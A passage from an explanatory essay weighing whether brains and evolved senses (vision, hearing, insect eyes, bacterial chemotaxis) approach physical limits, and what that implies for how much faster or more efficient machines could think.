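DaemonicSigil also objected that nothing in physics requires a computer to multiply with noisy currents. A digital multiplier takes in two eight-bit numbers, so it has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts instead of thousands. Cannell answered that this ignores how engineers would build the multiplier. By his estimate, even a minimal one contains about 10,000 transistors plus the wiring between them, and at eight bits it uses about as much energy as the noisy current does. Both calculations can be correct, because the 16-bit figure applies to a reversible multiplier, which un-computes all its intermediate results.

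Cannell's argument about wires held up worst. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) why the wires on real chips still use so much. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose roughly a million times more energy than necessary.

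Byrnes described several ways to close this gap, such as a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or a mechanical switch that carries many charges and so responds to a much lower voltage. He thought several of them were physically sound but didn't particularly expect a factory to make them work. He also rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so the wire has no chain of separate bits to copy and erase.

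Ege Erdil, one of the contestants, suggested testing the wire premise by looking for a real cable that would break Cannell's bound, and another contestant worked through the example of a coaxial cable. If one watt of signal enters 100 metres of this cable, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest turns into heat. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the lower of Cannell's two figures.

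Cannell conceded that "fundamental" was a poor word for his wire limit. He now described it as a trade-off in which bigger or slower wires can waste less energy. Coaxial cable wastes less, for example, but is far too thick to fit in a brain or a chip. He added that axons with fatty insulation and the copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit and distance, and because evolution and engineers arrived at them separately, he took this as evidence of a real barrier. Byrnes thought the agreement between Cannell's formula and real chips was a coincidence, since his own account of transistor voltages predicts similar losses.

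Another objection concerns the number of particles the brain uses. A commenter on the contest announcement noted that a single signal releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse and moves thousands of charged atoms, or *ions*, through the cell's membrane, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a precise multiplication needs about that many particles, but the number depends heavily on how precise synapses are. At five bits of precision instead of eight, about 1,000 particles would be enough, and his power estimate for all the synapses would fall from at most 1 watt to less than 0.02 watts.

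The result therefore depends mostly on the wire premise, which holds only for wires that are as small and fast as those in brains and chips and that dissipate the energy of every signal. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who ran the contest, had given a talk on Cannell's ideas. After more than 100 technical comments, he awarded prizes to four critics and wrote in the *Award Ceremony* post that he had become "much more skeptical". He judged the tile model probably invalid but found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

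Physicists who spoke to Open Philanthropy also took different views. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the Landauer limit. He noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to send roughly five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert argued that an organ that uses as much energy as the brain has presumably been under strong evolutionary pressure to save it. The two views are compatible, because a brain can be very efficient for something made of cells and still be far from the limits set by physics.

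### What neurons pay for information

In 1998, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and two colleagues measured how much visual information individual cells in blowfly eyes transmitted and calculated how much energy the cells used to do it. Cells get this energy from a molecule called ATP, and each molecule releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules, or 27 times the Landauer limit. Sending one bit across a synapse took about 10,000 ATP molecules. Sending one bit as a voltage along a cell, or as spikes, took between one million and ten million.

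The synapse figure is about 8 × 10^-16 joules per bit, or 270,000 times the Landauer limit. That is close to Yudkowsky's half a million, and to the 10^-15 joules that Cannell allows for a synaptic multiplication. So the two men can broadly agree on how much energy a synapse uses and still disagree about its efficiency, because they disagree about how much useful work it does with that energy.

Laughlin's team also found that weak channels use less energy per bit than strong ones. Halving the noise in a signal takes about four times as many ions but adds only about one bit. The brain can therefore save energy by spreading information over many weak, noisy connections.

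Most of the energy in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes to communication. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, puts the share at 80 per cent, but the share depends on what counts as communication. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* reports that, by most estimates, synapses in the mammalian cortex use more energy than spikes. Most of that synaptic energy goes to pumping ions back out of the receiving cell, according to *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*. Those ions deliver a message but also do the adding and multiplying, so the energy used to pump them out could count as either communication or computation.

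*Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology, notes that white matter, the insulated axons that form the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of the brain but uses less energy than grey matter. The insulated stretches have few channels for ions to leak through, so neurons use less energy pumping ions back.

Chips use an even larger share of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 million femtojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this energy use because each synapse stores its connection strength where it uses it. Cannell estimates that a computer that moved all the brain's connection strengths three centimetres, 100 times a second, would use 300 kilowatts for that alone.

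### Noise, thickness and size

Brains could in principle become more powerful with smaller neurons, faster axons, or more neurons and axons, but Fox describes how each of these changes makes something else worse.

Smaller neurons are noisier. A neuron produces a spike by opening *ion channels*, tiny protein valves in its membrane, and thermal vibrations can open or close a channel by accident. A stiffer valve would do this less often but take more energy to operate. Neurons have instead evolved to use many loose valves, so one accidental opening rarely matters. A thinner axon has room for fewer channels, and below a certain thickness a single accidental opening can set off a false spike.

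Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to that and probably produce about six false spikes per second, and if they were only slightly thinner, they would produce more than 100. This is the clearest case of the brain running into a physical limit, but the limit applies to axons that use these ion channels, not to metal wires of the same thickness.

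Faster axons take up more space and use more energy. Doubling an axon's signal speed requires making it about four times as wide, which uses about four times the energy.

Larger brains are harder to keep well connected. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which sit further apart and need longer axons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but axons don't thicken enough to prevent longer delays. White matter also increases faster than grey matter, which leaves a smaller share of the brain for cell bodies. Large brains compensate by grouping neurons into specialised areas with few long connections between them. If the bundle of axons joining the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep them as well connected as in smaller brains, it would push them so far apart that the extra delay would cancel the benefit.

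Primates partly escaped this problem because most of their neurons stay small. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons also roughly doubles, whereas in rodents it rises by only 60 per cent. Fox reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain.

Long connections seem to matter for intelligence, even though they take up space and energy. In a 2009 study, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate steps tended to have higher IQs. Another team, which included Edward Bullmore, found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. These are correlations and the second sample is small, but they fit the idea that saving on wiring limits cognitive ability.

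Laughlin doubts that these constraints set a hard maximum on brain function. He expects each further improvement to require more resources than the one before. An engineer who reaches that point can switch to a different technology, but evolution is limited to the kinds of cells that animals have had for more than half a billion years.

### An efficient brain is still a small one

Even if Cannell were right about the brain's efficiency, machines could still compute far more than a brain by using more energy, matter and space. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that the brain's power consumption reflects how much food our ancestors could find, and its size reflects how large a head a woman can give birth to. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its chips were 100 times less efficient than neurons, it could do as much computation as 500,000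 brains.

An AI could also use far more energy than a brain and still be affordable to run. In the contest thread, one critic imagined an AI that matched a person but used 1,000 times the power of a brain. That is 20 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs two dollars an hour, much less than a minimum wage in a rich country. Cannell accepted most of this but replied that efficiency would matter for robots and for running large numbers of AIs. The world produces less than five terawatts of electricity, enough to run at most 250 million of these 20-kilowatt machines.

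A machine also doesn't have to be cooled the way a brain is. Cannell argued that a much smaller brain would overheat because its surface would shrink faster than its heat output. One of his critics replied that he had used the formula for an object that cools by radiating, whereas blood and chip coolers carry heat away by direct contact. In the critic's calculation, halving the width of the brain halves the length of its wires, and therefore the heat, but also halves the distance the heat must travel to escape, so the temperature stays the same. Cannell doubted that a coolant could remove heat that quickly from such a small volume. The critic wasn't sure it would work in practice either, but noted that engineers could use liquid nitrogen, which animals can't.

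### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

The brain looks weakest next to electronics in speed. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in a chip's wires can travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster. The brain's slowness saves energy. Cannell estimates that running a brain-like circuit at a million cycles per second instead of a thousand would raise its power use from 10 watts to 10 kilowatts.

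In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this difference to estimate how much faster than a person a machine could think. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times per second, a ratio of at least ten million. They then assume that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike. On that assumption, the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

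The assumption of 1,000 steps looks reasonable. Suppose a neuron has to add up 10,000 inputs. A circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 14 rounds. If each round takes 20 transistor operations in a row, the sum takes 280, leaving 720 for computing the shape and timing of the spike. The assumed firing rate is more doubtful. Cannell puts the maximum at about 1,000 spikes per second, which would reduce the speed-up to 1,000.

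The figure of 10,000 describes what transistors could do in a purpose-built circuit with separate hardware for each connection. Today's AI chips instead keep connection strengths in memory and have to fetch them before each use. Cannell estimated that a single graphics chip of 2021 could do about as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run 1,000 copies of the network at roughly human speed, because each connection strength they fetched would serve every copy, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times faster, because they would have to fetch all the strengths 1,000 times as often. On such hardware, extra computing power gives Bostrom's collective superintelligence more readily than his speed superintelligence.

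A faster machine could also use methods that brains are too slow to use. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for signals to make only a dozen or so steps from one group of neurons to the next, so the brain has to use huge numbers of neurons at once in each step. A machine with time for thousands of steps could make each one depend on the result of the last, which for some problems takes far less computation in total.

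Physical limits would allow a machine to do the brain's computation 10,000 times faster. This would take 200 kilowatts at the brain's efficiency, or 20 megawatts at a hundredth of that efficiency, which a large data centre could supply. The time between spikes, about 10 milliseconds in a neuron firing 100 times per second, would shrink to one microsecond. A signal at half the speed of light covers 150 metres in that time, so the machine could fill a large building and still pass signals across itself as quickly, relative to its spike rate, as a brain does.

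Yudkowsky and Soares add that the laws of physics permit minds that think millions or even billions of times faster than people. A billionfold speed-up would be much harder than a millionfold one. The time between spikes would be 10 trillionths of a second, in which light travels only three millimetres. At the brain's efficiency, the machine would use 20 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large power stations, in a space smaller than a pea. It would have to be vastly more efficient than a brain, or think in a way that rarely required its parts to communicate.

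## Have evolved senses reached the limits set by physics?

The senses provide the best evidence that evolution can reach a physical limit. Physics sets a minimum error for any measurement made by an eye, an ear or a bacterium's chemical sensor. That minimum is a task limit, since no organism or machine could do better with the same signal. Researchers can calculate it and compare it with the organism's measured performance.

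### Seeing in the dark

Light arrives in packets called photons, at random moments. If a receptor catches an average of N photons per flash, the actual number varies by about √N. This variation, called *photon shot noise*, limits any visual system, however sensitive (Stöckl and Foster, 2022, *Night skies through animals' eyes*). It is only 1 per cent of the average at 10,000 photons but 50 per cent at four, so a dim object and a slightly dimmer one often look the same.

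Eyes also produce their own noise. Heat sometimes triggers a light-sensitive molecule, producing a signal identical to a photon's. Stöckl and Foster put the rate of these false signals at about 10 an hour in locusts at 25 °C and 360 an hour in toads at 20 °C.

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne tried to find out how few photons a person can see. Using themselves as subjects, they watched dim flashes that delivered an average of 50 to 400 photons to the eye, and after each one said whether they had seen it (Holmes, Victora and colleagues, 2018, *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light*).

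The eye loses an estimated 90 to 97 per cent of those photons. Hecht's team worked out how many must be absorbed for a person to see a flash by measuring how quickly flashes became easier to see as they got brighter. If a flash that people see half the time is made twice as bright, they will see it 75 per cent of the time if one absorbed photon is enough, and 97 per cent of the time if six are needed. The difference arises because random variation matters less when the numbers are larger. The results fitted a threshold of five to seven photons, depending on the observer.

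The flashes fell on about 500 *rods*, the receptors that people use in dim light. If seven photons land at random among these rods, the chance that any rod catches two is about 4 per cent, so a single photon must be enough to make a rod respond.

About 40 years later, researchers confirmed that rods respond to single photons by holding individual rods in a glass pipette and measuring the current through them. Dim flashes produced separate pulses of current, which were one size for one photon and a larger size for two. A rod still misses about two-thirds of the photons sent to it. The *cones*, which provide colour vision, are much less sensitive. According to *Direct measurement of darkness using a standard single-photon avalanche photodiode* (2024), colour vision responds to pulses of around 100 photons.

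### Can a person see a single photon?

Holmes and colleagues think Hecht's threshold of five to seven photons was too high, because people who want to avoid false alarms will say no when they are unsure whether they saw a flash. In 1972 Sakitt asked observers to rate each flash from 0 to 6 instead of answering yes or no, and the results suggested that some of them might need only one photon.

A flash from an ordinary lamp that averages one photon sometimes contains two or more, so it can't show whether people can see a single photon. For *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. One photon of the pair went to a camera and the other to the subject's eye. The team later kept only the trials in which the camera recorded exactly one photon.

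Each subject sat in a light-proof chamber for at least 35 minutes before starting. In every trial, two sounds marked two moments about 0.8 seconds apart, and a photon might arrive at one of them. The subject chose the moment when he thought a photon had arrived and rated his confidence from 1 to 3. Three men in their twenties completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 contained a confirmed single photon.

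They chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of those 2,420 trials, which is about 39 more correct choices than guessing would give on average. Guessing alone would do that well about one time in 18. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that about 6 per cent of the photons produced a signal in the eye, so even someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would be right in only 53 per cent of trials.

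The stronger evidence for single-photon vision comes from the trials in which subjects felt most confident. They were right in 60 per cent of these, and guessing would produce a result at least this good about one time in 1,000. Subjects were also right 56 per cent of the time when another photon had arrived within the previous ten seconds, but only 51.0 per cent of the time when none had, which is consistent with guessing.

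These results are weaker than they look. The most impressive ones come from subsets of the data, and examining several subsets raises the chance that one will stand out by luck. In control trials, almost none of which contained a photon, subjects scored 50.5 per cent. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in 12, so chance explains the main result almost as easily as it explains the controls.

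Holmes and colleagues thought that people can probably see single photons but called for a much larger follow-up. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues reported in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024) that subjects did no better than chance in their own nearly identical experiment, which had more trials but was not yet published.

Their published experiment suggests why. Five people did two tasks in the dark. In one, they chose which of two moments contained a flash. In the other, both moments contained a flash, and they chose the brighter one. If the brain received a signal from every photon, seeing a flash in darkness would take less light than the extra light needed to tell two flashes apart. Instead, people needed less extra light to tell two dim flashes apart than to see one flash at all.

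A threshold would produce this pattern. If the retina blocks the weakest signals, a lone photon has no effect, but a photon added to a flash already over the threshold does. Recordings from monkey retinas showed the same pattern in ON cells, which fire more when light increases. The results fitted a model in which two photons have to arrive together within a pool of about 2,000 rods. Matching human performance required a second threshold, in the brain.

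Blocking single-photon signals reduces false alarms, because heat can trigger a signal that looks exactly like one from a lone photon. Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila (2017), in *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, report that this stage of the retina removes up to 90 per cent of single-photon signals. In a model of the retina, this filtering cut false alarms more than thirtyfold and raised the light needed for 75 per cent correct answers by only about 40 per cent.

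Whether people can see a single photon is still an open question. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) treats single-photon vision as demonstrated, but van der Reep and Löffler note in *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (2025) that another experiment supports a minimum of two photons. The evidence against single-photon vision looks stronger because it includes a failed replication and a mechanism. Nobody disputes that people can see a handful of photons. Kilpeläinen's observers also come close to the limit set by photon noise when they compare two dim flashes.

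### Hearing and thermal noise

Heat limits hearing as photon noise limits vision. Air molecules strike the eardrum at random, so even a room with no other sound has a faint hiss.

By a rough calculation, the quietest tone a person can hear is about 30 times as powerful as the thermal noise at nearby frequencies. Thermal noise has a power of about kT for each hertz of frequency range, and kT is 4.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A person listening for a tone at 3,000 hertz also picks up noise from a range about 350 hertz wide, which contains about 1.5 × 10^-18 watts. The usual threshold of hearing is 10^-12 watts per square metre, or about 5 × 10^-17 watts over an eardrum of half a square centimetre.

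People with excellent hearing come closer than that, and the inner ear also adds thermal noise. Much more sensitive ears would therefore mostly let people hear the thermal noise of the air.

Some animals may do even better at particular tasks. *Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing*, a 1994 paper co-written by the physicist William Bialek, lists several cases where a nervous system performs about as well as physics allows. They include how frogs and crickets encode sounds and how bats time their echoes.

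### Insect eyes and the wavelength of light

An insect's compound eye has many small lenses, each of which provides roughly one pixel of the image. Smaller lenses allow more pixels. But light spreads out when it passes through a small opening (*diffraction*), so a lens that is too small gives a blurred pixel.

Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, explains how the biologist Horace Barlow used this to predict the size of the lenses. If an eye has radius R and lenses of width d, each pixel covers an angle of about d/R. Diffraction blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of light. The image is sharpest when the two angles are about equal, which gives

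d = √(λR).

The best lens for an eye with a radius of one millimetre is about 0.022 millimetres wide in green light, which has a wavelength of 0.0005 millimetres. Each pixel then covers about 1.3 degrees, more than twice the width of the full moon.

The formula also predicts that an insect with a head four times as large will have lenses twice as wide. Barlow measured insects of many sizes in Cambridge University's natural history museum and found that lens size increased with the square root of head size. Richard Feynman later compared the formula with a bee's eye, and the two agreed to within about 10 per cent.

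The prediction works best for large, slow insects that fly in bright sunlight. In dim light, a larger lens is worth some loss of sharpness because it catches more photons. Fast, acrobatic flight blurs the image, so smaller pixels wouldn't help.

An insect eye can be close to the best possible compound eye and still see poorly. Johnsen (2017), in *Open Questions*, points out that a compound eye as sharp as a human eye would have to be larger than a human head. The centre of human vision can resolve about a sixtieth of a degree. By Barlow's formula, a compound eye that sharp in every direction would have a radius of about six metres. A single large lens avoids this problem, but insects have kept the compound eyes they inherited.

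Flies also process what they see very efficiently. Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck recorded from H1, a neuron that responds to movement across a large part of the fly's view. They showed the fly a pattern that jumped by either 0.12 or 0.24 degrees, a difference of about a tenth of the spacing between the fly's receptors. From a few spikes in H1, they could tell which jump had occurred about 75 per cent of the time.

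H1 can do this because it combines signals from about 1,000 receptors. Each receptor sees a tiny change in brightness with a lot of random noise, and adding up many receptors averages out the noise. Bialek estimates the strength of the signal relative to the noise as

N (δ/φ)² C² Rt

where N is the number of receptors, δ is the size of the movement, φ is the width of the blur, C is the contrast of the pattern, R is the number of photons each receptor counts per second and t is the time available. In this experiment C²Rt was about 1, so the smallest detectable movement was the width of the blur divided by √1,000, or about 0.04 degrees. H1 needed about three times that. A more careful calculation, using the measured noise of the receptors, puts H1 within a factor of two of the limit for the first 30 milliseconds of its response.

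Researchers differ on how good the receptors themselves are. In *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology* (2015), Bialek describes them as nearly ideal photon counters up to about 100,000 photons per second, though with limited precision in time. Stöckl and Foster report that an insect receptor's response varies from one photon to the next. This variation adds as much noise as the photons themselves in dim light, and far more in bright light.

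### Counting molecules

Smell and taste have a similar limit, because chemicals arrive as separate molecules. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a single cell could measure the concentration of a chemical around it. *Know the single-receptor sensing limit?* (Aquino, Wingreen and Endres, 2015) compares this to counting photons in near darkness. A larger count has a smaller percentage error, so a cell can measure more accurately if it is larger, if the molecules move faster or if it counts for longer.

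Berg and Purcell were interested in bacteria such as *Escherichia coli*, which live partly by swimming towards food, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random direction and sets off again. It is too small to reliably compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one. If the concentration is rising, it swims for longer before it tumbles.

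Counting errors make this difficult. Suppose the food is aspartate, an amino acid, at a concentration of one micromolar. About 120,000 molecules then reach the cell's sensor each second, which gives a counting error of about 0.3 per cent over one run. If the concentration rises by 5 per cent per millimetre, it changes by only 0.07 per cent over a typical run of 0.014 millimetres.

Berg and Purcell assumed that a bacterium has to detect the change reliably within a single run. They calculated the minimum time it would need to count molecules to do so, and found that real runs last slightly longer. They concluded that bacteria sense chemicals about as well as physics allows. Many biophysicists accepted the argument. For example, Bialek and Setayeshgar wrote in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that Berg and Purcell had shown that molecule counting sets the limit on chemotaxis.

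### The measurement that overturned the bacterial case

For almost 50 years nobody compared a real bacterium directly with the limit, because nobody could measure how uncertain the cell was. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues found a way to measure this uncertainty and concluded that *E. coli* is far from the limit (*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, 2025; final version in *Nature Physics*, 2026).

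They began by asking what a bacterium needs to know. To climb towards food, it doesn't need the concentration itself, only how quickly the concentration is rising or falling as it swims. Mattingly and colleagues calculated how well an ideal observer could estimate this rate from the arrival times of the molecules. An ideal observer is a calculated decision-maker that uses all the information in a signal. In a shallow gradient, where concentration changes slowly with distance, it gains information at a rate of about

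γ / 4τ, where γ = 2rg²v²τ³.

Here r is the number of molecules arriving per second, g is the steepness of the gradient, v is the cell's typical speed along the gradient and τ is how long it keeps roughly the same direction. The result is in natural units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. The run duration τ matters most, because a longer run gives the cell a larger change to detect and more time to average out the noise. In the example above, γ is about 0.15, and the ideal observer would learn one bit about every 20 seconds.

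The next step was to find out how much information a real cell has. Molecules that bind to the receptors of *E. coli* change the activity of CheA, an enzyme that controls tumbling. Anything the cell learns about the gradient has to pass through CheA, so its activity shows how much information is available for steering.

Mattingly and colleagues measured this activity in single living cells. They attached fluorescent labels to two proteins that pair up more often when CheA is active. When the proteins pair up, energy passes from one label to the other and changes the colour of the light the labels emit.

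They needed three sets of measurements:

- **Response.** They stuck cells to glass and raised and lowered the aspartate concentration slightly, ten times each way. CheA activity changed quickly each time, then took about seven seconds to return to normal.
- **Noise.** They kept the concentration constant for about 20 minutes and recorded how much CheA activity varied anyway.
- **Swimming.** They tracked free-swimming cells to find their speed and how long they kept going in one direction.

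In shallow gradients, CheA activity carried at most about 1.4 per cent of the information in the arriving molecules. Slow, random changes in CheA activity obscured most of the rest, because they were much larger than the changes caused by random molecule arrivals. The loss was smallest at a concentration of around one micromolar. At lower concentrations there were fewer molecules to respond to, and at higher ones the cell became less sensitive.

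In the steepest gradient they considered, the share rose to about 10 per cent. When the change in concentration is large, an ideal observer already has nearly all the available information, so even a poor sensor can get a little closer to the ideal observer's performance. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that the cells were counting molecules more accurately.

A few cells could be much better than average, so the team also estimated how much cells differ. A cell better than 95 per cent of the others would be about five times closer to the limit than the average cell, but still well short of it. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the three sets of measurements came from different cells, and the team had to assume that the differences between cells in each set were unrelated to those in the others.

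The study also identified the mistake in Berg and Purcell's argument, which was to assume that a bacterium must be right on every run. A bacterium that is right slightly more often than it is wrong will make progress over many runs. Berg and Purcell's assumption requires γ to be above 5.3, but simulated cells climbed the gradient with γ at 0.15.

### Would a better sensor help?

Mattingly and colleagues argue that *E. coli* would benefit from more information. They had earlier found that the bacteria climb chemical gradients almost as fast as possible given the little information they have. In their later simulations, an ideal cell with the same swimming ability climbed much faster.

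In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on the study, the physicist Robert Endres (2026) calls the work compelling but suggests that the cells "may not need more" information. He cites a 2019 study by Douglas Brumley and colleagues in which performance varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels. He also mentions work suggesting that noise can be useful, because it produces occasional very long runs that help bacteria explore when food is patchy. He would like to see detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry, since the study he is commenting on relies mainly on information theory.

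These views can be reconciled. A bacterium that climbed gradients faster would reach food sooner, but evolution favours a better sensor only if that advantage outweighs the drawbacks. Mattingly and colleagues list several possible trade-offs. The sensor has to work across a huge range of concentrations and detect many different chemicals, and amplifying weak signals probably takes energy. Migrating swarms of *E. coli* also create much steeper gradients than those in the experiment, and a crude sensor may be good enough to follow them.

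*E. coli* packs its receptors into a dense cluster, whereas a cell that needed to catch as many molecules as possible would spread them evenly over its surface. This supports the view that counting molecules isn't the main problem.

Another bacterium, the marine *Vibrio ordalii*, may do better, but this is disputed. Brumley's team estimated that its accuracy was within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues reply that this limit was too low. Brumley's model treated each tenth of a second as a separate measurement, but the bacterium keeps its direction for about 0.45 seconds, so an ideal cell could average over that whole time. The limit depends on the cube of the time, so using 0.45 seconds raises it by a factor of about 90, which would put *V. ordalii* more than 500 times below it.

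This correction looks right, but it only recalculates the limit. Nobody has yet measured the signals inside *V. ordalii* the way Mattingly and colleagues did for *E. coli*.

### What "near the limit" means

The table shows how close each sense comes to the limit that applies to it.

| Sense and task | Limit | How close | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod detecting light | One photon | Responds to single photons but misses about two-thirds | Darkness |
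| Person detecting a flash | One photon | Needs a few absorbed photons; the evidence for one is weak | Eyes adapted to the dark |
| Person comparing two flashes | Photon noise | Close | Very dim flashes |
| Person hearing a tone | Thermal noise in air | About 30 times the noise power | Quiet, around 3,000 hertz |
| Bee's lens size | Diffraction | Within about 10 per cent | Compound eye |
| Fly's H1 neuron detecting movement | Photon noise, receptor noise and blur | Within a factor of two | First 30 milliseconds |
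| *E. coli* sensing aspartate | Random arrival of molecules | About 1 per cent of the information, or 10 per cent | Shallow gradient, or steep |

Most of these limits are calculated with part of the animal's design held fixed. H1 performs within a factor of two of the best possible performance with the signals from a fly's eye, but a better eye would provide better signals. The limit for *E. coli* is likewise calculated for the cell's actual sensor size and swimming speed, and a larger, faster cell would have a higher limit.

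Coming close to a limit can also be easy. Insects arrange their receptors in a regular grid, while human receptors are scattered irregularly. Bialek and his collaborators calculated how much information each arrangement would capture. The grid was best, but over a wide range of conditions a random arrangement captured only a few per cent less. An eye could therefore have a nearly perfect arrangement without precise tuning by evolution. H1's performance is more impressive, because a neuron that combined its 1,000 inputs at random would not detect movements ten times smaller than the spacing between receptors.

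## Does what holds for the senses hold for thinking?

Natural selection pushed a fly's motion detector to within a factor of two of a physical limit, so perhaps it did something similar for human thought. As an argument, the idea has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection drove the senses close to the limits set by physics.
2. Selection also acted on cognition.
3. Human cognition is therefore probably close to its own limit, and no machine could surpass it by much.

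The first premise is only partly true. Human vision in very dim light supports it, but *E. coli* falls far short of the limit on its sensing. Most of the limits that animals approach are also calculated with part of the animal held fixed, so the equivalent claim about thinking would be only that people think roughly as well as anything could with 1.4 kilograms of slow, noisy cells.

The second premise is true, but selection favours intelligence only as far as it leads to more surviving descendants. Even if both premises were fully true, the conclusion would follow only if thinking resembled sensing in the ways that let selection perfect the senses.

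### How thinking differs from sensing

Distinctively human thinking is recent. Animals have had eyes for more than half a billion years. Common estimates put the age of language at 50,000 to 150,000 years, or roughly 2,000 to 6,000 generations, and writing goes back only about 200 generations. This point applies less to abilities that people share with other mammals, such as remembering places, because selection has had far longer to improve them.

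Selection also works best when every small change helps. A rod cell that catches slightly more photons is slightly better than its predecessor. But a better way of organising thought might need several changes at once, each useless or harmful alone, and selection doesn't favour a change for benefits that come only later. Insects may have kept their compound eyes for much the same reason.

The goal also has to stay fixed. Catching photons has been useful in the same way throughout the history of eyes, but proving theorems didn't help our ancestors have more children, and modern science uses abilities that evolved for other purposes.

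The fourth difference is between a component and a whole system, since a nearly perfect sensor doesn't guarantee nearly perfect behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reanalyses an experiment in which a tethered fly tried to turn as its surroundings rotated. The fly's steering carried 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation, while the motion-detecting neuron H1 alone carries about 100 times as much about this kind of stimulus. The experiment measured only one dimension of steering, and a free fly might do better.

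Adaptation extends beyond the sensors into the brain. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, review experiments on how people see textures, which depends on visual areas well beyond the eye. Researchers measured which patterns of light and dark vary most in photographs of natural scenes, predicted that people would be most sensitive to those, and found an excellent match. One study tested more than 300 combinations of patterns. These results show that the brain divides its sensitivity sensibly among textures, but they don't show how close its overall performance comes to a limit. Explaining sensitivity to object shapes in the same way is still an open problem.

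### Scoring people against an ideal observer

A more direct test is to compare people with an ideal observer, as Mattingly's team did with bacteria. Experimenters hide a pattern in random visual noise, like the snow on an untuned television, and find the faintest version that a person can reliably identify. They then work out how faint the pattern could be for an ideal observer to do equally well. The person's *efficiency* is

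E(ideal) / E(human)

where E is the energy of the pattern at that threshold, which is proportional to the square of its contrast. At an efficiency of 4 per cent, a person needs 25 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or five times the contrast.

People do very well at some simple tasks. According to *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, an influential 1981 study by Arthur Burgess and colleagues found that people were about 50 per cent efficient at comparing the contrast of simple patterns, with a range of 20 to 70 per cent. Later studies found values as low as 10 per cent, generally when the patterns had high contrast.

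Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, moved on to solid objects. They made pictures of a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each from eight viewpoints, and showed one of the 32 pictures in noise for a second. The subject had to name the object, whatever the viewpoint. The ideal observer compares the noisy picture R with the clean picture T(i,j) of every object i from every viewpoint j, and chooses the object with the largest value of

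Σ exp(−‖R − T(i,j)‖² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the eight viewpoints, ‖R − T‖² is the total squared difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel, and σ is the strength of the noise. Each term in the sum is proportional to the probability that noise would have turned that clean picture into the one on the screen.

Efficiency averaged 3.3 per cent for shaded objects, 2.7 per cent for line drawings, 4.5 per cent for large silhouettes and 7.8 per cent for small ones. The sample was only two people, both of whom co-wrote the paper, but their scores were similar. A follow-up, *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects* (Braje, Tjan and Legge, 1995), tested whether people were failing to use fine detail. Removing that detail for both people and the ideal observer did not improve efficiency.

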